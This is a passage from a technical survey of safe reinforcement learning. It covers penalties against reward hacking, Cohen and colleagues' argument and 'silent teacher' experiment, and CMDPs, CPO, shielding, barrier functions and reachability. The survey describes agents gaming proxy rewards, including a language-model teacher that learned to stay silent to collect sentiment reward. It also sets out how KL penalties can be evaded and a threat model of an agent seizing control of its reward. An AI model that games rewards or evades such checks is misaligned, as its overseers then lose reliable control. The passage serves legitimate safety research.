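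Recent training methods for agents still apply penalties to actions or outputs. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which addresses unnecessary tool use, penalizes the KL divergence between the trained and reference models' outputs, which may include the results of tool calls. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) also uses a reference policy, for a search agent that alternates between reasoning, tool calls and tool responses. Tool responses don't add to such a penalty directly, because their probabilities are the same under both models once the call is fixed. A call that overwrites a database is therefore penalized no more than an equally unusual call that reads from it.

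*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of web agents, applies a separate KL penalty at each step. It assumes that the reference policy gives every available action at least some minimum probability, which keeps the penalty finite but means that no action is ruled out. With a minimum of 0.1%, the divergence at a step can't exceed 6.9 nats, whatever the action does to the website.

### When the hack is closer than the improvement

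A penalty on visited states can't help if the hack looks more like the base policy than the desired behavior does. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four gridworlds. In one, Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives an undeserved bonus. In each gridworld, they trained a safe policy in a version without the hack, a hacking policy on the proxy reward, and an ideal policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty weight would rank the ideal policy above the other two.

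Write J for a policy's proxy reward and D for the distance between its visited states and the safe policy's. When the hack is farther from the safe policy than the ideal one is, the weight λ has to satisfy two conditions:

- λ < (J_ideal − J_safe) / D_ideal, or the penalty also blocks the improvement.
- λ > (J_hack − J_ideal) / (D_hack − D_ideal), or the hack still pays.

Suppose the safe policy earns a reward of 0, the ideal policy earns 5 at a distance of 2, and the hack earns 10. If the hack is at a distance of 6, the ideal policy scores highest with any penalty weight between 1.25 and 2.5. If the hack is at a distance of 3, no weight works, because the weight would have to be below 2.5 for the ideal policy to beat the safe one and above 5 for it to beat the hack. If the hack is no farther away than the ideal policy, it scores higher at every weight, because it has a higher reward and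 no larger penalty.

The next table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. The softmax policies choose each action with a probability that depends on its estimated value. The others choose the action with the highest estimated value but act at random 5% of the time.

| Policies | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
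|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes worthless rocks pay ten points, no run had a suitable weight.

This test is stricter than the guarantee in Theorem 5.1, which only rules out doing worse than the base policy. Opryshko and colleagues require the penalty to favor the ideal policy. They also compared finished policies and did not run ORPO, which might have found a policy in between that was safe and still better than the base policy. The base policy matters too. In the tomato task where ORPO did so well, it was a well-trained policy with some random actions added, so a better policy was close to it. In practice, designers who most need a large improvement start with a base policy that is far from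 the one they need.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that filters the experiences an agent learns from. When a new experience has an unexpected reward, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies with the agent's current estimates of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the agents performed about as well as ones trained on the true reward. The method doesn't need to measure distance from a safe policy, but it does need initial data without any hacking, and it fails if the agent has already learned to value the hack. In the tomato task, it also needed a model of the environment that could distinguish watered plants from plants that only looked watered.

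### When the base policy is itself a prediction

So far the base policy has been one the designer trusts. But a language model's reference policy is usually a learned imitation of human writing, and an agent can be close to the imitation without being close to the people it imitates. Suppose a human bookkeeper never deletes records, but a model of the bookkeeper gives deletion a 1% chance because its training data can't rule it out. An agent that matches the model exactly, and so deletes records 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of zero from the model but infinite from the human.

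Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that this gap can be large enough to make the penalty ineffective. They consider an ideal imitator that keeps every computable explanation of the human's behavior and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express. Each extra bit of program length halves the initial weight. Their argument has four steps:

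1. Take any program that predicts the human well, and some simple event that has never happened before.
2. Change the program so that it behaves as before until the event occurs and then pursues maximum reward. The change adds some number of bits, B, mainly to describe the event and the reward.
3. The data can't count against the changed program, since both versions have made identical predictions so far. It keeps at least 2⁻ᴮ times the weight of the original.
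4. Once the event occurs, the imitator therefore gives a probability of at least about 2⁻ᴮ to reward-seeking behavior. An agent can switch to that behavior at a total cost of about B bits, or 0.69 · B nats.

The switch to seeking reward adds to the divergence from the trusted policy only once, however long the agent goes on seeking reward. If B were 100, the switch would add about 69 nats. Averaged over a million later steps, that is 0.00007 nats per step, which would barely count toward a per-step limit.

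More training data barely helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Limiting total variation distance instead of KL would be worse, because the agent would then raise the probability only of actions that maximize its reward, even if the base policy imitated the human perfectly.

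The theorem does not show that every agent will behave this way. The ideal imitator can't be computed, and real language models only loosely resemble it. The agent must also be capable enough to find a near-optimal strategy, and that strategy must be harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that such a strategy would often be harmful, because an agent could secure the highest reward by taking control of the reward.

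A chi-squared penalty for the switch would be far larger, because it grows with the probability ratio instead of the ratio's logarithm. When the logarithm is 20 nats, the ratio is about 485 million. This is an inference from the definitions, and Cohen and colleagues did not test it. A discriminator would also have to estimate the ratio in situations that the base policy almost never reaches.

### The silent teacher

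To test whether real models show a similar weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent's reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a small sentiment model. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. They used a fixed budget because they could not find a constant per-token penalty that worked. The penalty was either too weak once the agent had found a high-reward strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything.

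With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short empty turns fitted more rewards into the conversation. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to more silence, so further empty turns used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly its whole budget on the same strategy but succeeded less often.

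When a GPT-3.5 model compared the conversations, it chose the untrained base model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. Spreading the same budget over longer conversations lowered the average divergence per token but didn't make the agent behave more like the base policy. With 10 nats, empty turns were about as frequent as in shorter conversations, and with 20 they were more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total KL divergence, not the average per token.

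With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers think it implausible that the teacher is persistently silent in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind. If so, the agent was farther from the human data than from the model of that data, as the theory predicts. The experiment is small, with three agents at each budget after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little, and the models are old. It also doesn't test the claim that near-optimal strategies are simple in general. But it does show that a small budget is enough for an agent to move a language model into a pattern that the model then continues by itself.

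### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to change the base policy. Instead of averaging over all explanations of the human's behavior, a pessimistic imitator keeps the most plausible ones and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability goes to asking a human for help. Here is how this might work with three plausible models of a bookkeeper:

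| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post the entry | 90% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Query the invoice | 10% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Delete the records | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 13% |

If the retained models include the true model of the human, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so an upper limit on the first also applies to the second. If the agent gives any probability to an action the human would never take, the divergence is infinite. The designer can make the chance of discarding the true model as small as desired by keeping enough models.

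Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that an imitator's requests for help become rare over time, but nobody knew how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might approximate it, though the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models could share the same blind spot. The method also limits how far an agent can surpass the people it imitates, and it requires someone to be available when the agent asks for help.

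## What do safe reinforcement learning methods bound: a total, every state or every run?

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn reward while limiting a separate cost, such as the size of a bookkeeping agent's errors. Most methods limit the average total cost per run. Others limit the largest cost at any step, the expected cost of the rest of a run, or the total cost of every run.

### A limit on the average total

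A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) caps the expected discounted total of each cost. If C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s and d is the limit, a policy satisfies the constraint if

E[ Σₜ γᵗ · C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Among the policies that satisfy every such constraint, the agent looks for the one with the highest expected reward. In terms of the occupancy measure μ, the constraint is

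Σ μ(s, a) · C(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · d

If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the left side is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in unsafe states. With γ = 0.99 and d = 10, that share can be up to 10%.

The constraint is linear in μ, and so is the expected reward. If a designer knows all the transition probabilities of a small environment, linear programming can find the best μ directly. It needs one more set of linear conditions, to make sure that some policy could produce μ. For every state s′,

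Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · P(s₀ = s′) + γ · Σ μ(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a)

Linearity also means that low-cost runs can offset very costly ones. An agent meets an average budget of $25 per run if one run in 100 costs $2,500 and the rest cost nothing. The next table compares four bookkeeping agents over runs of 1,000 steps, without discounting. The cost of each step is the size of the agent's error at that step.

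| The agent's errors | Average total per run | Average of each run's largest error | Runs that cost more than $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cents at every step | $25 | $0.025 | 0% |
| $1 at 25 steps of every run | $25 | $1 | 0% |
| $2.50 at every step, in 1% of runs | $25 | $0.025 | 1% |
| One error of $2,500, in 1% of runs | $25 | $25 | 1% |

A CMDP with a limit of $25 accepts all four.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

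Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a limit on changes in action probabilities to protect a limit on total cost. During training, the designer can measure the current policy's cost but not the cost of the policy that the next update will produce. CPO estimates the new cost by assuming that the new policy will visit the same states as the current one. This is reasonable only if the policy changes little, so CPO keeps the average KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities below a step size δ. Each update has four steps:

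1. Run the current policy and record its states, rewards and costs.
2. Find the change with the highest estimated reward that keeps the estimated cost within d and the KL divergence within δ.
3. If no change satisfies both limits, choose one that only reduces the cost.
4. Shrink the change until the recorded data confirm that it meets the limits.

The new policy can still exceed the cost limit because its states will differ from the recorded ones. To bound the excess, Achiam and colleagues use the cost advantage of an action, which is how much it adds to the expected total cost compared with the current policy's usual behavior in that state. Let m be the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. Then

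new policy's cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · m / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over the run. The other comes from Lemma 3, which bounds how far the visited states can drift. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the excess can be as large as

0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001 × m ≈ 1,400 · m

If each step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is useless once m is above about 0.07. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995, which raises the factor to about 5,600, while their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

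Much of this looseness comes from Lemma 3. A step size of 0.01 allows an average total variation distance of about 0.07 between action probabilities. For that distance, the lemma gives an upper bound of 7 on how far the states drift, although the maximum possible drift is 1. Using 1 instead would reduce the factor from 1,400 to 200.

In practice CPO did much better than its guarantee. Simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower strip, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in every task, and earned at least as much reward as a method that adjusted a penalty during training. That method usually met the limit by the end of training but sometimes exceeded it earlier. With a fixed penalty, the results depended heavily on the penalty's weight. A four-legged robot had very high costs with a weight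 of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

The limits still applied only to averages. In the smallest apple task, each bomb hit counted as 1 and the limit was an average of 0.1 per run, so a robot could hit a bomb in about one run out of ten and still meet the limit.

### A limit on the largest cost

A limit on total cost doesn't suit some harms. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. A state-wise constraint requires the cost to stay at or below a limit at every step, and in its strict form it must hold in every run. According to the survey, methods that guarantee this even during training generally need prior knowledge, such as a model of the environment, a simulator or a bound on how abruptly the environment can respond.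 Without it, the agent may have to try a dangerous action to find out that it is dangerous.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, settle for a weaker condition that needs no such knowledge. Their method, SCPO, limits the average of each run's largest cost. Reinforcement learning is built to handle sums, so they turn the largest cost into a sum. The state includes M, the largest cost so far, and each step adds only the amount by which its cost exceeds M:

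increment = max( C(sₜ, aₜ) − M, 0 )

If a run's costs are 2, 1, 5 and 3, the increments are 2, 0, 3 and 0, which add up to the largest cost, 5. SCPO limits the expected sum of these increments much as CPO limits the expected sum of costs.

This measure doesn't count repeats, so once a robot has hit an obstacle, further collisions of the same size add nothing to it. But if every violation has a cost of 1, the average largest cost equals the share of runs with at least one violation, so a limit of 0.01 allows violations in at most 1% of runs. The limit doesn't guarantee this when costs vary in size. In the bookkeeping table, the agent that makes $2.50 errors throughout 1% of its runs has the same average largest error as the one that is always 2.5 cents off.

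Zhao and colleagues compared SCPO with eight other methods on 14 main tasks in which simulated robots had to reach a goal. Hazards were areas where the cost rose the deeper a robot went, and touching a pillar added a cost of 1 per step. This table shows the tasks with eight obstacles.

| Robot and obstacle | Reward, CPO | Reward, SCPO | Cost per run, no constraint | Cost per run, CPO | Cost per run, SCPO |
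|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, hazards | 2.64 | 2.58 | 0.541 | 0.294 | 0.143 |
| Point robot, pillars | 2.64 | 2.42 | 3.481 | 0.566 | 0.259 |
| Swimmer, hazards | 2.63 | 2.56 | 0.484 | 0.420 | 0.153 |
| Drone, hazards | 2.42 | 2.38 | 0.456 | 0.694 | 0.048 |
| Four-legged robot, hazards | 2.61 | 2.59 | 0.187 | 0.133 | 0.033 |
| Two-legged robot, hazards | 2.62 | 2.58 | 0.327 | 0.178 | 0.055 |

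SCPO had the lowest cost per step on all 14 tasks and the lowest cost per run on 12. Its reward was 1% to 3% below CPO's in five of the six rows and about 9% below it among the pillars. Each contact with a pillar adds at least 1 to a run's cost, so SCPO's average cost of 0.259 means at most 26% of its runs included a contact. With four pillars, its average was 0.0064, or at most 0.64% of runs. Each figure averages only two training runs.

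However, these results don't show that limiting the largest cost is better than limiting the total. Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero for every constrained method. Costs are never negative, so the average total can be zero only if practically every run has zero cost, and the same is true of the average largest cost. CPO and SCPO therefore had the same target, and SCPO got closer to it. One possible reason is that CPO discounts costs late in a run and SCPO doesn't.

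In an additional test with a humanoid robot, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per run than several other methods, because the robot took longer routes around the hazards and so needed more steps in each run.

### A limit that holds in most runs

To control how often single runs go wrong, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, also take account of how much the largest cost varies between runs. Their method, ASCPO, requires

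average largest cost + k · variance of the largest cost ≤ w

for some chosen number k. The largest cost then stays within w in a share of runs that is at least

1 − 1 / (k²ψ + 1)

where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy under consideration can have.

For the agent that makes $2.50 errors throughout 1% of its runs, the largest error averages $0.025, with a variance of about 0.062. With k = 40, the left side of the constraint is $2.50, so this agent fails a limit of 5 cents. The agent that is always 2.5 cents off has no variance, so its left side is 2.5 cents and it passes.

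The guarantee weakens as ψ gets smaller, even though policies that vary less are more predictable. With k = 40, it covers 99% of runs if ψ is 0.062 but only 62% if ψ is 0.001. The safety margin is proportional to the variance of the costs, which shrinks faster than their standard deviation. A designer who wants 99% confidence therefore has to raise k as the agent becomes more consistent. The researchers report high rewards in robot simulations, with fewer violations than earlier methods.

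### A limit that applies again after every step

The expected cost at the start of a run can be low even if the agent sometimes reaches a situation from which heavy costs are almost certain. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a constraint to prevent this. After every history the agent might reach, the expected discounted cost of the rest of the run must be at most θ(s), a threshold for the current state s.

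With a threshold of $25 in every state, this constraint rules out the agent that makes $2.50 errors throughout 1% of its runs, because after the first error its expected remaining cost is nearly $2,500. But it allows the agent that makes a single $2,500 error in 1% of its runs, if the error is equally likely at any step. Before the error, that agent's expected remaining cost is never more than $25, and afterwards it is zero. The constraint doesn't count costs from earlier in the run, so it doesn't limit the run's total cost.

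A policy that looks only at the current state may do badly under this constraint. In Gan and Mandal's example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state, where it can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The first starting state has a threshold of 0, and the other two states have thresholds of 1.

Suppose an agent handles invoices for two clients on the same screen. One client allows no shortcuts and the other allows one. If the agent can't remember whose invoice it is handling, it must never take the shortcut, so it earns nothing. With that memory, it takes the shortcut only for the second client and earns γ/2 on average, or 0.495 with γ = 0.99. A CMDP with an average cost limit of 0.495 would allow the same reward, but the agent could also earn it by taking the shortcut half the time for each client.

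Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for large problems. Allowing memory makes the problem easier, although the number of possible histories grows exponentially. For each state, their algorithm computes which combinations of future reward and cost are achievable. Instead of storing its whole history, the agent keeps one such pair as its target. At each step it chooses an action, then updates the target according to the state it reaches.

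For a fixed discount factor, the algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it can still be very long. The basic version checks a grid of reward and cost pairs for each state, and with γ = 0.99 and errors of at most 0.1 in reward and cost, each grid has about 160 billion points. A more practical version searches only for the corners of the achievable region, and Gan and Mandal demonstrate it on a problem with four states and five actions. The algorithm also requires a complete model of the environment.

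### Turning a budget into a limit on the next action

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts a budget for a whole run into a check on each action. The check allows an action only if its predicted cost is at most

remaining budget / remaining steps

and replaces any other action with a safer one. In dense or rapidly changing traffic, the method multiplies this threshold by a factor below 1.

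With $25 for 1,000 steps, the first action may cost up to 2.5 cents. No action can cost more than what is left, so the total stays within the budget in every run, not only on average. This holds only if the predicted costs are correct and a cheap enough alternative always exists.

The rule can block useful actions even when the budget could easily cover them. An agent that has spent nothing still can't make a $1 error, even for a large reward, until only 25 steps remain. The agent in the table that makes 25 errors of $1 per run would have to make them all in the last 25 steps.

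The budget rule gets stricter only if an action costs more than predicted, although Tomashevskiy describes the check as getting stricter as costs accumulate. After an action that costs the full 2.5 cents, $24.975 remains for 999 steps, which is again 2.5 cents per step. A cheaper action raises the next threshold. Any other tightening of the check has to come from the traffic factor.

In four driving simulations, each with four levels of changing traffic, the check reduced a learned policy's average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%. The improvement was smallest in the most changeable merging traffic, where the rate fell from 2.54% to 1.98%. Tomashevskiy didn't test a fixed threshold for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from tracking the budget.

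The paper doesn't report how much the check reduced reward either, but it gives a theoretical limit. If the check replaces at most a share η of actions and each replacement changes the immediate reward by at most Δ, the total change is at most η · Δ / (1 − γ). With η = 1%, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss would be at most 1 unit of reward. But the proof compares the original and replacement actions in the same state at every step, so it leaves out how replacements change later states. The true loss could be much larger if one replacement sends the car down a different road.

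### Who defines the cost

All these guarantees apply to the cost function, which may not match the actual harm. Achiam and colleagues labeled some states as unsafe and gave each a cost of 1. Gan and Mandal's method needs a cost for every action in every state and a threshold for every state. Tomashevskiy used a different measure of danger for each driving task, such as the distance to merging vehicles or to the edge of the road. Some cars still crashed, so either these measures missed some dangers or no safe action was left to choose.

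In most methods covered by the survey of state-wise constraints, the agent learns to predict costs from experience. The designer doesn't have to write a formula for predicting them, but training still requires a signal that marks when a cost has occurred. The agent will treat any harm that this signal misses, such as a payment filed under a misleading description, as having no cost.

The penalty on visited states, which reduced reward hacking in the diabetes simulation, requires only recordings of a base policy, not a cost function. But it discourages unfamiliar states even when they are harmless, while a well-chosen cost function lets the agent find better methods that nobody has recorded.

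## When does a check on each action guarantee that the states stay safe?

A check on each action guarantees safe states if every action it allows leads to another safe state where the agent again has an allowed action, whatever the environment does. Checking only that the next state is acceptable isn't enough, because the agent might have no safe action once it gets there. Designers can derive a check that gives this guarantee from a limit on states, but they need a model of the environment, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

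### The braking example

A car is driving at 20 m/s toward an obstacle and can brake at up to 5 m/s². At speed v it needs v² / (2 · 5) meters to stop, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. Suppose that every tenth of a second, a program checks only whether the car's current action will make it hit the obstacle before the next check. The car covers 2 m in that time, so the program allows full speed until the obstacle is about 2 m away. Even if the car brakes fully from there, it hits the obstacle at 19.5 m/s, because it needed to start braking 38 m earlier to stop in time.

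A better check allows an action only if the distance d that remains afterwards is at least the stopping distance at the new speed:

d ≥ v² / 10

With 41 m left, the check rejects keeping the same speed, because the car would then have 39 m left and need 40 m to stop. It allows full braking, which leaves the car with 39.03 m at a speed of 19.5 m/s, from which it needs 38.03 m to stop. Full braking reduces the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount, so a car that satisfies the inequality can always keep satisfying it by braking fully.

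In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) use this example to show that some states are unsafe under any policy. They also trained a driving policy with a limit on its average cost, then tested it on a grid of 10,000 combinations of starting distance and speed. The combinations from which it avoided a crash were a poor match for those that satisfy the inequality.

### Computing an invariant set

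The states that satisfy the inequality form an invariant set, which means that in each of them some available action always keeps the agent inside the set. The states where the car simply hasn't crashed yet don't form one. To find the largest invariant set inside a safe set S₀, a designer can repeatedly remove states:

Sₖ₊₁ = all states in Sₖ where at least one action keeps every possible next state in Sₖ

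The process stops when a pass removes no states. The check then allows an action only if all its possible next states are in the remaining set.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a hot-water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 99 liters. An open valve adds 1 to 2 liters per second, and users draw up to 1 liter per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The state therefore includes the level, the valve's setting and the time until the setting can change. Near the top of the tank, the removal goes as follows:

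1. If the valve has to stay open for at least one more second, remove all levels above 97 liters, because 2 more liters could exceed the limit.
2. If it has to stay open for at least two more seconds, remove all levels above 95.
3. If it has to stay open for three more seconds, remove all levels above 93.

The check therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, even though the tank couldn't overflow in the next second. After similar passes near the bottom, the check also forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 liters.

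In a problem with finitely many states, the process always ends. It removes only states from which the environment could eventually force a violation, so no larger invariant set exists. If the process removes the starting state, no check can guarantee safety. For example, if the valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds, opening it could add 100 liters, so opening it would never be safe. But keeping it closed could let the tank run dry, so the process would remove every state.

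### Shielding

Alshiekh and colleagues call their check a shield. To build one, the designer states the safety rules in a formal language and supplies a simplified model of what the environment might do. A program combines these into a game in which the environment picks each new observation and the agent picks each action. The agent wins if it never reaches an unsafe state. Solving the game gives the states from which the agent can always win. These states form an invariant set. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second.

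The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Replacement works even with a policy that was trained without the shield. But an agent whose unsafe choices were always replaced during training may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place afterward.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits its model could force a violation afterwards. A coarser model fits more environments, so the shield blocks more actions. In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

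### Control barrier functions

Cars and robots have continuous states, so a program can't go through them one by one. A control barrier function is a formula h(x) that is at least zero in safe states and negative elsewhere. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state x some available action u satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α( h(x) )

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink, but the maximum rate at which it may do so falls as h approaches zero, and at zero it can't shrink at all. If α(h) = h, the margin after t seconds is at least e⁻ᵗ times its initial value, so it never becomes negative.

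For the car, the distance to the obstacle doesn't work as h. It shrinks at speed v whatever the driver does at that moment, so close to the obstacle no action satisfies the inequality. Ames and colleagues describe a general solution, which is to choose an emergency maneuver and define h as the smallest margin that would occur during it. With full braking as the maneuver, this gives

h = d − v² / 10

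If u is the car's acceleration, then ḣ = −v · (1 + u/5). With α(h) = h, the inequality allows accelerations up to 5 · (h/v − 1). The next table shows this limit at 20 m/s.

| Distance to the obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the driver or the learned policy requests more than this, the controller picks the allowed action closest to the request. The car therefore slows gradually instead of braking fully at the last moment. A steeper α would let the car keep its speed longer.

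### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts from the unsafe states and works backward. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe it as a game between a controller that steers away from the unsafe states and a disturbance that pushes toward them. If l(x) is the distance from the unsafe states, the value of a state is

V(x) = the smallest l reached during the run, if both sides play as well as they can

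If V(x) is zero or less, the disturbance can force the system into an unsafe state despite the best possible control. All other states are safe. With an unlimited horizon, they form the largest invariant set, as *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes.

Suppose the road surface can reduce the car's braking to anything between 4 and 5 m/s². The worst disturbance holds it at 4, so V = d − v²/8 and the car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. A formula gives V here, but most systems require solving an equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the car's distance and speed give 10,000 states, while an aircraft model with eight variables would have 10¹⁶. Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, but the designer then has to bound the approximation error to keep the guarantee.

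### What each method needs

| Method | What the designer must supply | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Formal safety rules and a finite model that includes everything the environment might do; the basic version needs no probabilities | The model has to be small enough to solve but detailed enough to leave useful actions |
| Control barrier functions | Equations for how the state changes, limits on the actions, and a suitable h | Finding h when the actions are limited |
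| Reachability analysis | The same equations, the unsafe states, and bounds on disturbances | The cost of the calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables |

Unlike a limit on average cost, all three require the designer to know in advance where actions can lead. Some methods fill gaps in the model with learned estimates. One, described in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, combines a barrier function with a partly known model and learns the rest from data. Its guarantee depends on accurate estimates of the uncertainty in the learned part.

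### When the model is wrong

A guarantee against disturbances up to a certain size doesn't cover larger ones. If the car's brakes deliver only 4 m/s² but the check assumes 5, the check lets the car get as close as 40 m to the obstacle at 20 m/s. Even with full braking from there, the car hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. Planning for 4 m/s² would prevent this, but the car would have to slow down earlier even on dry roads. If ice then reduced the braking to 2 m/s², a car that started braking from 20 m/s at 50 m would still hit the obstacle at 14.1 m/s.

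Ames and colleagues point out that control barrier functions can correct some errors. If noise pushes the system slightly outside the safe set, h is negative, and the inequality then requires actions that raise it again. This works only if such actions exist. When the car is already too close to stop in time, full braking only keeps h from falling further, and the car crashes.

A shield can fail more abruptly. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the agent automatically wins the game if the environment does something the model rules out, so the shield allows every action from then on. That is reasonable for a proof about environments that fit the model, but a designer could instead have the shield switch to an emergency maneuver.

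*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a barrier-function system on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. The system enforced limits on altitude, position and g-force while a pilot deliberately tried to break them, and it passed all 14 tests. Its simple computer model treated the aircraft as a single point, ignored wind and assumed that the g-force would follow each command after a short delay, without overshooting.

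The researchers enforced the g-force limits of 0.2 and 4 g by capping the command, relying on that last assumption. In flight, the measured g-force exceeded the limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than assumed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin to the command or using a better model to limit the g-force itself. Capping the command, an action limit, was equivalent to limiting the g-force, a state limit, only in the model.

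For altitude and position, the system repeatedly simulated an emergency maneuver, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It counted the state as safe if the turn would stay within the limits and end safely. As the margin shrank, the system mixed more of the maneuver into the pilot's commands. This method avoids the huge grid that reachability analysis would need, but it recognizes a state as safe only if this one maneuver works from there. The system therefore intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. The aircraft also bobbed gently when the pilot kept pushing against a limit.

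### When the agent can't see the whole state

Suppose the car's sensor can be wrong by up to 3 m. A check that requires a measured distance of 40 m could let the true distance fall to 37 m, so it has to require 43 m to keep the true distance at 40 m or more. If the size of the error changes during a run, a fixed margin is either too small at times or larger than necessary.

*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes uncertainty in the state, so the controller works with an estimate of the state and a measure of its accuracy. The method enlarges the unsafe set when the estimate is poor, and treats surprising measurements as moves of limited size by an opponent. In simulations, it nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when ordinary reachability analysis treated the estimate as exact. It also restricted the controller less than equally safe methods that added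 a margin for uncertainty.

Tracking the uncertainty makes the calculation much larger. A car with an uncertain position and heading needs nine state variables instead of three, so Paudel and Borquez use a neural network rather than a grid. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for a fully known state. At each moment the true state is safe with at least a chosen probability, such as 99%, but the chance of at least one collision during a long run could be much higher than 1%.

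### Shields learned from data

The removal process treats a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe set the same as a certainty. If every action carries some risk of leaving the set, the process removes every state. In that case, a designer can limit the probability of a violation instead.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build such a shield for environments whose transition probabilities are unknown. The shield tracks the probability of a violation that the agent is still allowed. For each state, it also has an upper bound on the risk of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. It permits an action if the average of these bounds over the next states is no higher than the allowed probability.

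For example, suppose the agent may break a rule in at most 5% of runs. In 100 trials, the action it is considering led to state A 90 times and to state B 10 times. The risk of breaking the rule from then on is 1% in A and 30% in B. If the observed frequencies are exact, the average risk is 0.9 · 1% + 0.1 · 30% = 3.9%, which is within the limit. But with only 100 trials, the true probability of reaching B could be as high as 17.6%, at 95% confidence. The risk could then be 6.1%, and a cautious shield wouldn't let the agent always choose this action. With 1,000 visits to B in 10,000 trials, the highest plausible risk falls to about 4.1%, and the shield would allow it. The researchers use wider ranges than these, because all their estimates have to be right at once.

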